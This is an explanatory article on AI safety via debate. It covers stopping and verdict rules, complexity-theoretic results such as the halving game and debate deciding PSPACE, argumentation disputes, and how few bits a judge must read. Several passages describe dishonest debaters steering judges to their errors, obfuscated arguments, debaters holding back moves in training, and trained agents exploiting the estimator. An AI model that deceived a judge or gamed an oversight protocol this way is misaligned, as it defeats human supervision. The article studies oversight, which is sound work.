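# Judging when an AI debate has settled a question

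## What does it mean for a debate to settle a question?

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about the answer to a question, and a judge who is usually less capable than either of them then picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced the idea. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, and a person rating a long contract or a large piece of code may miss a flaw in it. A second AI system that is rewarded for exposing flaws could find it. The hope is that someone who could never have answered the question can still tell which debater won the argument about it.

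In a debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. Neither has an assigned side, and both may give the same answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's gain is the other's loss. Developers would run many such debates and train the debaters on the results. After training, developers can take the opening answer and skip the debate, so a wrong verdict does harm well beyond its own question because it rewards whatever habit won the debate.

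### From Alaska to the passport office

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. Comparing the two places could involve climate, cost, company and taste, but the debate has narrowed to how quickly the judge can get a passport, which the judge can look up.

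The dispute narrows because the debaters must stick to one line of argument. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she would have lost, since Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The full case for the right answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint. It is far too big to show anyone, so a debate follows a single branch. That branch is evidence about the whole tree only if strong opponents chose it. If Bob attacks where he thinks Alice is weakest and fails, his other attacks would presumably have failed too.

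An early commenter on the forum post *AI Safety via Debate* found the example unrealistic and asked why Alice would raise the passport knowing that Bob had a strong reply. Irving agreed that the example was overly simple and suggested thinking about debates of two to four steps with more realistic counterarguments. The objection still has some force, because debaters who foresaw everything would skip most of the narrowing, and only the threat of it would keep them from opening with dishonest answers.

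*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example. One debater submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that one function returns a wrong value on a particular input. The first debater traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge now has to check only the version number, not the rest of the code.

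### Over, and true

"Settled" can mean that the debate has ended, with a winner chosen and nothing more for the judge to hear. It can also mean that the winning answer is true. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) distinguish the two in their mathematical model. They give each debate a termination condition and an outcome, and separately define "debate error" as the distance between the outcome and the true answer.

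The transcript is the record of everything the debaters said. The stopping rule is the condition under which the judge hears no further argument, and the verdict rule determines the winner from the finished transcript. These two rules, together with the rules on who speaks, when and about what, make up the debate protocol. A designer can write down the whole protocol beforehand but can't directly control the error, which depends on how the debaters argue and how well the judge evaluates them.

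Suppose Bali is the better choice and expedited service works as Bob says. A judge who stops after Bob's first statement picks Bali, one who stops after Alice's objection picks Alaska, and one who waits for Bob's reply picks Bali. All three debates have ended, and the first and third verdicts are right, but the first is right by luck because the judge had not yet thought about passports.

### Five ways to stop

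In the 2018 proposal, a debate ends when a debater who no longer expects to change the judge's mind resigns. Resigning directly shows what the debater believes about the judge. It is good evidence of truth when the loser is capable and the judge is open to correction, but poor evidence when the loser missed an available reply or when the judge believes a falsehood so firmly that an honest debater gives up. An honest debater may also know that the opponent's argument contains a flaw but be unable to find it, which is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that this debater loses under the classic protocols.

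Other protocols run until they reach a claim that the judge can check. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob picks one, Alice splits that, and so on to a set depth, where a human judges the last subclaim directly. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's. She loses immediately, with no human involved, if her claim does not follow from her subclaims or is too sensitive to a few of them. If the human is right, a mismatch proves that Alice said something false, although her original answer could still be true and badly defended. A match does not prove that everything she said was true, because a false subclaim may be on a branch that Bob did not pick. Li and colleagues therefore repeat the game many times before they trust a win for Alice.

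Sometimes the debaters agree. The hoped-for outcome in the 2018 proposal is that both give the same true answer from the start. In the forum discussion, Irving himself worried that debaters might be drawn to such ties, so that both want to give the same answer even when it is slightly wrong. Evidence from a related set-up suggests that models can come to agree without becoming much more accurate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven language models judge whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then after seeing each other's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 pieces that could be followed throughout, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in one round, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous. Asking each model to look again alone reproduced about four fifths of the convergence. Shu's models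 were not rewarded for beating one another, so the study doesn't test the two-debater game, but it weakens the case for treating agreement reached during an exchange as independent evidence. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that language models share training data and blind spots.

Irving and colleagues explicitly rule out stopping a debate because the judge feels sure. The holiday debate shows why, since its judge could have felt sure after each of the first three statements. Kovařík and Carey construct a worse case, in which the question is whether the number of 1s among some hidden digits is odd or even. The debaters uncover one digit per turn, and 1s are known to be rare. If every digit happens to be a 1, the judge concludes after each turn that no more 1s are coming, becomes nearly certain of an answer, and then switches to the other answer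 at the next digit. The judge's confidence is high throughout but is no guide to the right answer. Irving and colleagues propose asking for the judge's opinion after different statements; if it still swings at the end, the debate is not working. Stopping early on confidence requires further assumptions about the evidence still to come, of the kind used in statistical stopping rules.

Finally, a debate can run out of time or turns. This is normal in theoretical work, and harmless there because the design allows for it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) fix the length of the debate in advance and require that the honest side can force the right result within it. Without such a design, the limit can decide the verdict. Kovařík and Carey study debates in which each debater reveals one fact per turn for N turns. If the answer depends on at most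 N facts, an honest debater can reveal them all without the opponent's help, and best play leads to the truth. With N + 1 relevant facts, the error can be as large as the scale allows. For example, if a claim is true only when every item on a long list is true, the honest side has to show each item, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. A dishonest debater can also stall by using one turn to raise a problem that takes several turns to explain away.

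Irving and colleagues would let a debater claim that a question is too deep to resolve within the budget, but the debater would have to demonstrate it. If Alice says that a game cannot be resolved in 100 moves, she and Bob play it, with Bob trying to win within that limit and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob fails, "unresolved" is the correct verdict. A judge who accepts such claims too easily will never learn anything. Irving and colleagues admit that they could measure only part of any imbalance in how often debaters claim ignorance, because people would notice if debaters did so constantly but might not notice if a debater failed to do so when it was warranted.

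### The judge as a procedure

To prove that verdicts are true, theorists replace the judge with a verifier, a procedure with limited time or limited queries that accepts or rejects a claim. They consider only yes-or-no problems, such as whether a given number is prime. They count a procedure as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

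The discussion below uses three classes of problem. P contains the problems that a polynomial-time procedure can solve. NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time procedure can check. Finding the proof may be infeasible, as with the factors of a huge number, but checking a proposed factor takes one division. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes.

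Irving and colleagues line these up with forms of supervision. Write H for a polynomial-time judge and q for the question. A judge working alone computes H(q), which gives P. A judge who checks one system's proposal x can decide whether

∃x H(q, x),

"there is an x that H accepts", and this gives NP. With an opponent who may reply y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Alice wins if there is a statement x that the judge H accepts for all replies Bob could make. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" to this condition, and with polynomially many rounds, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE.

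Human judgment is not available as a program, so theorists add an oracle, a black box that answers one simple yes-or-no question in a single step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a literature review on caffeine and learning, where one query might be whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. The verifier's queries represent real people's time, so there should be few of them. The debaters can also query the oracle, on the assumption that they have learned to predict what people would say. The well-known theorems about efficiently checking a single powerful prover fail when the computation includes an oracle, and the paper recovers efficient checking by making two provers compete.

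The oracle also fixes what "true" means in these proofs. The true answer is the one that a full computation built on the oracle's replies would give, so by definition the human behind the oracle cannot be wrong. A commenter on the forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) asked what happens if people are systematically biased, for example towards believing cheerful claims. Irving replied that debate is a shortcut through a large computation made of human judgments, and that bias can already spoil the computation itself.

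Within the model, a protocol needs two properties. Completeness means that a debater defending a true answer can win, and soundness means that a debater defending a false answer can be beaten. In the 2023 definition, Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", with two thresholds c > 1/2 > s. If the true answer is yes, an honest Alice gets the verifier to accept with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If it is no, an honest Bob keeps that probability at or below s, whatever Alice does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between c and s.

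Completeness and soundness are each trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that always accepts is perfectly complete and one that always rejects is perfectly sound. Some protocols give up some of one to protect the other. The prover-estimator protocol of 2025 rejects true claims when the only arguments for them are too delicate. If Alice loses under this protocol, her claim may be false, or she may only have had arguments that were too delicate.

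### Can win, and does win

Completeness and soundness concern optimal play. They establish that a winning strategy exists, but the debaters may not follow it, just as a chess player can lose from a winning position. The theorem therefore applies to a real transcript only to the extent that the debaters play well. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew whether near-optimal play would still be honest. Their whole proposal rests on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

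The evidence for that claim is mixed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), language models debating subjective questions were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, yet their arguments against their own beliefs tended to get higher ratings for quality in side-by-side comparison. Speaking second was also an advantage. Kovařík and Carey would treat that advantage as a warning sign, because if swapping the order of speakers changes the scores a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

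Guarantees also differ in how much the honest debater must know about the opponent. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues give Bob a dominant strategy, a fixed rule for choosing which subclaim to pursue. It works against every Alice and on each individual question, provided the game is repeated often enough. Honest Alice also has a dominant strategy if she can break her claim down in a way that is not too delicate.

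A Stackelberg guarantee is weaker. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before choosing a reply. The follower has a good reply to each fixed strategy, but may need a different reply for each one, just as no single throw in rock-paper-scissors beats all the others. The soundness of prover-estimator debate is a Stackelberg guarantee with Alice as the leader. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the winning Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which requires her strategy to be fixed first. The result also holds on average over a range of questions, so Bob may still lose to a false claim on any one of them.

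Someone with a single transcript can rely on a dominant-strategy guarantee if they know that Bob followed the strategy, but to rely on a Stackelberg guarantee they need reason to think that this Bob had adapted to this Alice through training. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat "training reached an approximate equilibrium" as a claim that a developer must defend with its own evidence, including evidence that the debaters did not hold back good moves during training. That claim may be hard to defend. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied trained agents in prover-estimator games and found that the agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or into play that conveyed no information.

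## Why can a judge referee a question too hard for the judge to answer?

An amateur at Go usually cannot tell whether Black can win from a given position. But if two strong players finish the game, the amateur can check that the moves are legal and count the score. Irving and colleagues compare debate to this situation, since the judge sees a single branch of the possible arguments, just as the amateur sees a single finished game.

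Complexity theory gives an exact version of the comparison. In this version, the judge is a polynomial-time procedure, and two players with unlimited computing power make polynomially many statements of polynomial length. If both play perfectly, such debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Proving this requires showing both that every PSPACE problem has a debate that the honest side wins and that no debate of this kind decides a problem outside PSPACE.

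### A game with two variables

Take the claim "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of them is true", where x and y can each be true or false. In symbols it is

∀x ∃y (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y).

The first bracket requires at least one of x and y to be true, and the second rules out both being true. Bob denies the claim, so he picks x. Alice defends it, so she picks y after hearing his choice. She wins every time by picking the opposite value, so the claim is true, and the judge only has to look at two values.

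Swapping the quantifiers changes the claim to "there is a y such that for every x exactly one of them is true". Alice now has to pick y first, and Bob copies her. The two values then match, so Bob wins every time and the claim is false. The part in brackets is the same as before, but a single y now has to work for both values of x, whereas in the original claim y could depend on x. The players speak in the order of the quantifiers, and the one who speaks later can adapt to the other's choice.

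Longer formulas work the same way. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes a game in which one player sets the "there is" variables and the other sets the "for every" variables, in the order they appear. The formula is true exactly when the player defending it has a winning strategy. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible combinations of values, or about 10^30. A finished game contains one of them, and the judge only has to put those 100 values into the formula and check whether they satisfy it.

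Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time procedure can translate any PSPACE problem into one of them. Irving and colleagues cite this textbook fact, which lets them finish their proof in two lines. A more direct argument, which repeatedly splits a long computation in half, shows where debate's power comes from.

### Ten rounds for 1,024 steps

Suppose a program runs for 1,024 steps. The judge can check any one step but doesn't have time to check them all. Everyone agrees on the starting state. Alice says the program ends in a state that means "yes", and Bob says it doesn't.

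Alice has to write down the final state and also the state after step 512. If her final state is wrong, then she has made a false claim about steps 1 to 512 or about steps 513 to 1,024, because two correct halves would make a correct whole. Bob names the half he disputes. Alice then gives the state in the middle of that half, Bob picks again, and the disputed stretch shrinks:

1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

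After ten rounds, one step is left. The judge carries out that step from the state Alice gave before it and compares the result with the state she gave after it. Alice wins if the two match, and otherwise Bob wins.

If the true answer is yes, Alice can give the true state every time, and the last step will check out whichever halves Bob picks. If the true answer is no, she has to start by claiming a false final state. Whatever midpoint she invents, her claim about at least one half is false. Bob can run the program himself, so he can keep picking a false half until a single false step is left. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so a million steps take about 20 rounds and 2^100 steps take 100.

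The debate stops at a fixed depth, which the designer can work out before it begins, whether or not the judge feels convinced. The judge checks only the step at the end of one path, out of 1,024 steps. That step is good evidence because Bob chose the path and wanted to find a lie. If he had tossed a coin in each round instead, he would have reached a lie confined to a single step in only one of 1,024 debates on average.

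Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting prime numbers. The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. The debate could go as follows.

| Round | What Alice claims | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 primes from 0 to 7, and 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 1 prime from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 1 prime from 12 to 13, and 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
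| 4 | 14 is not prime, and 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up to the total Alice is defending, then whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could choose where to put the extra prime, but she couldn't leave it out. For the numbers below 2^n, the debate takes n rounds, whereas the fastest direct method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

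### Why the class is exactly PSPACE

The halving argument covers every problem in PSPACE. Suppose a program needs S bits to record its full state, where S grows polynomially with the size of the question. Those bits can take at most 2^S values. A program that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever, so a program that finishes must do so within 2^S steps. Halving a stretch of 2^S steps down to one step takes S rounds, and in each round Alice writes down a state of S bits. The debate is therefore about S² bits long, which is still polynomial, and the judge has one step to check.

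Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can decide any question that a debate of this kind can decide. It works out who would win by trying every possible debate. It writes down a possible first statement by Alice, a possible reply by Bob, and so on to the end, and then runs the judge's procedure. Then it changes the last statement and runs the procedure again. At each of Alice's turns it records whether any continuation so far wins for her, and at each of Bob's turns whether all of them do. This takes exponential time but little memory, because the computer can erase each branch once it has the result, keeping only the current debate and a short note for each turn.

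Smarter debaters therefore cannot extend debate beyond PSPACE, though they may be needed to reach that limit. The limit holds as long as the judge runs in polynomial time, the debate has polynomial length, and both players hear everything.

Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains questions too hard for a polynomial-time judge. PSPACE contains P, and almost all complexity theorists expect it to be larger, but if the two classes were equal, the judge could answer all these questions alone. The debate papers of 2026 refine the theorem without changing its basic result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count how many bits the judge has to read, and Li and colleagues look for protocols that still work when the debaters' computing power is limited.

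### Alternation and the number of rounds

Both halves of the proof are much older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer used them to study an imaginary kind of computer, taking the midpoint technique from earlier work by Walter Savitch. A nondeterministic machine can branch into several possible computations, and it accepts if at least one branch accepts. Chandra and colleagues added a kind of branching in which the machine accepts only if all the branches do. They called a machine with both kinds of branching an alternating machine. A "some branch" step corresponds to a turn for Alice, and an "all branches" step to a turn for Bob.

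They proved that alternating polynomial time equals PSPACE, which is the debate theorem in other words. They also proved that alternating polynomial space equals EXPTIME, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time 2^p(n), where n is the length of the question and p is a polynomial. The second result corresponds to a game whose current position always fits on a board of polynomial size but which may last for exponentially many moves. Removing the length limit therefore lets the players settle everything in EXPTIME, which includes all of PSPACE, but the judge would have to sit through an exponentially long game. The length limit in the stopping rule thus affects which questions a debate can settle, as well as how long the judge has to listen.

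At the other extreme, a designer might fix a small number of statements, regardless of the question's length. Debates with n statements, starting with Alice, decide the class Σₙ**P**, level n of the polynomial hierarchy. Level 0 is P and level 1 is NP. An example of a level 2 question is whether a logical formula has a shorter equivalent. Alice writes down a shorter formula, and Bob tries to give values of the variables for which the two formulas give different results. The judge evaluates both formulas on Bob's values. Without Bob, the judge might have to try every combination of values to be sure that Alice's formula was equivalent.

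Irving recommended thinking about debates of two to four steps, which belong to these low levels. Most theorists expect every level to be larger than the one below, so a debate with a fixed number of steps probably settles much less than one whose length can grow with the question. Proving this would also prove that P and PSPACE differ.

### One prover, or two who cannot hear each other

Bob can even just toss coins, as he does in a version of the game that Feigenbaum describes and credits to Christos Papadimitriou. The referee must accept with probability at least 1/2 if Alice's claim is true and less than 1/2 if it is false. These games also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, but the two probabilities may be so close that no practical number of repetitions could tell them apart. László Babai and Shlomo Moran required a clear gap, with acceptance at least 2/3 of the time for true claims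 and at most 1/3 for false ones. With polynomially many rounds, these games still decide exactly PSPACE.

That last result is usually written IP = PSPACE. IP stands for interactive proof, in which one untrusted prover answers questions from a verifier who tosses coins. A coin-tossing Bob almost never found the lie in the halving example, but random checks work here because the proof rewrites the computation as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so a lie about one small part shows up nearly everywhere and a random check is likely to catch it.

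A single-prover proof needs a description of the computation that the verifier can turn into algebra. Nobody has such a description of human judgment, so single-prover proofs for AI oversight need further assumptions about the computation or the human answers. The halving argument uses two debaters and only needs someone who can check a single step, which can be a question put to a person.

The rules can also stop the players from hearing each other. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) describes refereed games, in which two competing provers each exchange private messages with the verifier. If each prover has one turn, taken in parallel, the games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With any polynomial number of turns, they decide exactly the problems in EXP (also called EXPTIME). Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved the PSPACE result and showed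 that the longer games can decide everything in EXP. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo had already shown that they can decide nothing more. Gutoski and Watrous reported that little was known about games with an intermediate number of turns, such as a constant number.

Privacy helps because a player who has not heard the other's answer cannot tailor a story to it, which is also why police question suspects separately. An open debate with one statement each can only settle problems up to level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy, whereas private messages extend this to PSPACE in the same number of turns. With private messages, the players may have to randomize, because neither can see what the other has done before choosing a move.

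The EXP result also removes the doubt about whether the judge could have answered alone. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP, so with private messages a polynomial-time judge can referee some questions that it cannot answer.

Irving and colleagues lean towards less privacy and suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. They expect this to make strong play easier to learn and deliberate lies trivial to detect, though a debater who detects a lie may still be unable to refute it. In theory such a debate stays within PSPACE, since both players see everything.

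### Disputes in which players can take moves back

Researchers in formal argumentation, a branch of AI and logic, study disputes with no preset depth. They usually start from a list of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which, and ignore what the arguments are about. *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2001) analyses a game in which a Defender and a Challenger take turns attacking each other's most recent argument. If the Challenger gets stuck, they can go back and attack an earlier argument of the Defender's, while a stuck Defender can withdraw everything except the original argument and start again. The Defender can't repeat a set of arguments that has already failed. The dispute ends when a player has no legal move on their turn, and the other player wins.

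One of their examples is an argument about a holiday. The Defender proposes Bali, and the Challenger objects that the passport will not arrive in time. The Defender offers to pay for expedited service. The Challenger goes back and objects that the flights are too expensive. The Defender can't reply that the budget just covers the flights, because that is incompatible with paying for expedited service, so the Defender has to start again. This time the Defender answers the passport objection by proposing to leave a month later, and can then reply that the budget covers the flights. The Challenger has no objections left and loses after eight moves. If the Defender had proposed the later date at once, four moves would have been enough.

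The Defender won despite playing badly because the quality of play cannot change who wins. Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that, for a given argument, either every terminated dispute is a successful defence or every one is a successful rebuttal. Good play can only shorten the dispute. In the halving game, by contrast, Bob loses if he picks a true half by mistake, because Alice can tell the truth from then on.

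Letting players correct their mistakes can make disputes long. A dispute over finitely many arguments always ends, but showing that an argument has no defence may take a very long time. Dunne and Bench-Capon show that such disputes can serve as proofs in propositional logic, and that they are no more efficient than proofs in a system without the "cut" rule, which lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. Some logical truths have only exponentially long proofs in that system, so some bad arguments take exponentially many moves to defeat. Deciding whether an argument has a successful defence is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP. When a defence exists, the Defender's final set of arguments is a short proof of it.

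Winning also means less here than in the complexity theorem. Under the rule called credulous acceptance, the Defender wins exactly when the argument belongs to some set of arguments that don't attack one another and that together answer every attack from outside. If "go to Bali" and "go to Alaska" attack each other and nothing else attacks either, the Defender can win with either one. A win therefore shows that a position is defensible, which is weaker than showing that it is true. Sceptical acceptance is stricter because the argument must belong to every such set that is not contained in a larger one.

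*Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) shows that in other dialogue games, termination, outcome and complexity all depend on how readily the speakers assert and accept claims. The written rules alone therefore do not determine what the end of a dialogue means. A "confident" agent may assert anything for which it has an argument. A "careful" agent may do so only if it has no stronger argument for the opposite, and a "thoughtful" agent needs an argument that survives the counterarguments it knows of. The paper makes similar distinctions about accepting claims. A debater rewarded only for winning has an incentive to behave like the confident agent.

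### How far the analogy carries

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem requires debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and a judge who makes no mistakes. The halving game shows what goes wrong when each of these conditions fails.

Unlimited computing power matters because the debaters have to know the midpoints. In a dispute about 2^100 steps, an honest Alice must give the true state after 2^99 steps, and Bob must know whether the state she gives is correct. No physical computer could run the program that far. Debate makes the judge's work tiny without reducing the debaters' work, and when the honest debater cannot do that work, an obfuscated argument can win.

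Perfect play matters because the debate never returns to a half that Bob did not choose. Suppose exactly one half is false in each round and Bob identifies it 95% of the time. He will catch the lie in about 60% of ten-round debates, since 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, but in less than 1% of 100-round debates. Adding rounds makes the method more powerful, but it also gives the players more chances to make mistakes.

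Errors by the judge can do even more damage, because the debaters choose which step the judge sees. Suppose a judge would be wrong about 1% of the 1,024 steps, or about ten. These errors would hardly matter if the debate ended on a random step, but a dishonest Bob can steer an honest Alice to any step he likes, since halving the remaining steps ten times leaves just one. If Bob knows of even one true step that the judge would reject, he can win every debate, even though the judge is right about 99% of the steps.

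We also don't know whether people can judge isolated steps reliably. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in an area of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that a certain lemma contains the first mistake. The dispute narrows to whether the "free functor" from sets to groups is unique, given that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Alice can't then object to one earlier statement after another, because she has committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues still expected readers to feel uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't.

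The halving game does not work for some questions, even with perfect players and a perfect judge. Suppose the program simulates something random, such as the weather, and the judge wants to know what typically happens. Alice can choose the random disturbances so that each step looks plausible but the whole sequence is extremely improbable, like a coin landing heads 1,024 times in a row. Bob then has no false step to point to. Fixing all the random numbers in advance would restore the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical AI systems could learn to play that game, especially when small changes have large effects. They left open how to design a natural debate for such questions.

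## How much of the debate must the judge read?

The theorem that debate decides PSPACE gives the judge polynomial time, which is enough to read the whole transcript. A human judge may not have that long, since a debate of a million words takes about 70 hours to read at an ordinary pace. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that, for every problem that debate can decide, the number of bits a judge must read to always reach the right verdict grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

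### Counting reads

In this model, the question is a string of n bits, and a function f gives its true answer, 0 or 1. Alice and Bob both see the whole question and take turns writing bits. The judge then reads bits one at a time from the question or the transcript, and can use the bits already read to choose the next one. The *debate query complexity* of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge must read for some debate protocol to always give the right verdict, provided the honest debater plays well.

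Each bit the judge reads counts the same, whether it comes from the question or the transcript. The transcript's total length doesn't count, so the debaters can write as much as they like if it helps the judge read less.

### One bad gate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit how much the judge reads by using cross-examination, a technique from earlier research on debate. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to one alleged error, and the judge checks only that part of the computation.

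The computation is a circuit, a fixed network of gates that everyone knows in advance. Each gate takes two bits, from the question or from other gates, and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1.

Suppose the question is whether the string 1010 contains an odd number of 1s. Three XOR gates can answer it. Gate A combines the first two bits, gate B combines the last two, and gate C combines the outputs of A and B. The true values are A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, so the answer is no. Alice says yes and has to write down a value for every gate. She could try any of these:

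| Alice writes | Bob names | What the judge finds |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1, C = 1 | C | The inputs 1 and 1 should give 0, and Alice wrote 1 |
| A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 | B | The question's last two bits, 1 and 0, should give 1, and Alice wrote 0 |
| A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 | C | The output is 0, so Alice has conceded |

When Alice's answer is false, Bob can always find a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. He follows the circuit from the question towards the output and stops at the first gate where Alice's value is wrong. The inputs to that gate are right, so her value cannot follow from them. If Alice's answer is true and she writes the true values, every gate passes the check.

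The judge reads Bob's message to learn which gate he means, then Alice's value for that gate, then the gate's two inputs. Naming one of s gates takes log s bits, with logarithms to base 2, so

DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3.

With three gates, the judge reads five bits, one more than the four needed to read the whole question. With 2^20 gates, about a million, the transcript is over a million bits long, but the judge reads 23 bits, 20 for the index and 3 for the values. That is about one bit in 46,000. Doubling the number of gates adds one more bit for the judge to read.

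A second bound depends on the circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from the question to the output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt a game that Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson invented to study circuits. The circuit consists of alternating layers of AND and OR gates. One debater claims the output is 0, and the other claims it is 1. If an AND gate outputs 0, at least one of its inputs must be 0, so the first debater points to one. If an OR gate outputs 1, at least one of its inputs must be 1, so the second debater points to one. They continue down the circuit until they reach a bit of the question, and the judge reads the whole path and that bit. This gives DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1.

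The depth bound never improves on the size bound by as much as two reads, because a circuit of depth d with two inputs per gate has fewer than 2^d gates. It can be far worse, since for a circuit with 2^20 gates and a depth of 1,024, the judge would need 1,025 reads instead of 23. The depth game's advantage is a short transcript, because the debaters write only the path.

### Cross-examining the judge

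As far as anyone knows, cross-examining the computation itself doesn't help with the hardest problems in PSPACE. If the smallest circuit for a problem has 2^n gates, then log s + 3 is n + 3, and the judge would read less by reading the whole n-bit question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by cross-examining the judge's work instead.

Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length, such as the halving game. A judge would normally read it and run a polynomial-time procedure to name the winner. A circuit of polynomial size m can carry out that procedure. Alice then writes the value of every gate in the circuit, Bob names one gate, and the judge checks it. The judge reads log m + 3 bits. If m is n^c for some constant c, then log m is c log n, which is logarithmic in n.

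Applying the trick again to the new judge, who reads fewer bits, does not reduce the number of reads further. A judge who reads ℓ bits may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates, and cross-examining that circuit takes ℓ + 3 reads, three more than before.

The argument covers PSPACE and also a slightly larger class, PSPACE/poly. A procedure for a problem in PSPACE/poly may use some extra information, called advice, which has polynomial length and is the same for all questions of a given length. The main theorem states that

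PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)},

where O(log n) means at most some constant times log n. Cross-examining the judge proves that every problem in PSPACE/poly needs only that many reads.

Conversely, any debate whose judge reads at most ℓ = a log n bits can be cut to polynomial length, however long the transcript. The judge has one place to look first, at most two places to look second, depending on the first bit, at most four third, and so on. Over all possible debates, that makes at most 2^ℓ − 1 places, which is less than n^a. The debaters can skip any round in which the judge would never read either bit, leaving fewer than n^a rounds. If a later move depended on a skipped round, the honest debater imagines that round, working out their own bit and assuming that the opponent wrote 0. They still win, because their strategy wins against every opponent, including one who wrote 0 in those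 rounds.

The judge's reading rule also fits into a polynomial-size table that lists where to look next after each possible sequence of bits. The definition of DQC doesn't require the rule to be computable, and the rule may differ for each length of question. The proof therefore supplies the table as advice, which is why the theorem is about PSPACE/poly and not PSPACE.

### Why the judge cannot read less

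Many functions depend on every bit of the question, meaning that for each bit there is some question whose answer changes when that bit flips. One example is whether the number of 1s is odd. For such a function, the judge must be able to reach every bit in some debate. If no debate led the judge to bit 17, two questions that differed only in bit 17 would have the same winner, even when their true answers differed. A judge with ℓ reads can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 places, so reaching all n bits requires ℓ to be greater than log n.

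For the odd-or-even question, this nearly determines how many reads the judge needs. With 2^20 bits, the judge needs at least 21, and cross-examining a circuit of XOR gates takes 23.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for a question of a million bits, "verification requires only around 20 queries", however complex the problem. Twenty is about the minimum for a function that depends on every bit, but the constant hidden in O(log n) can make the number several times larger. If the judge's procedure needs a circuit of n² gates, cross-examination takes about 43 queries, and with n³ gates it takes about 63. The number therefore depends on the problem, though it is still tiny next to a million.

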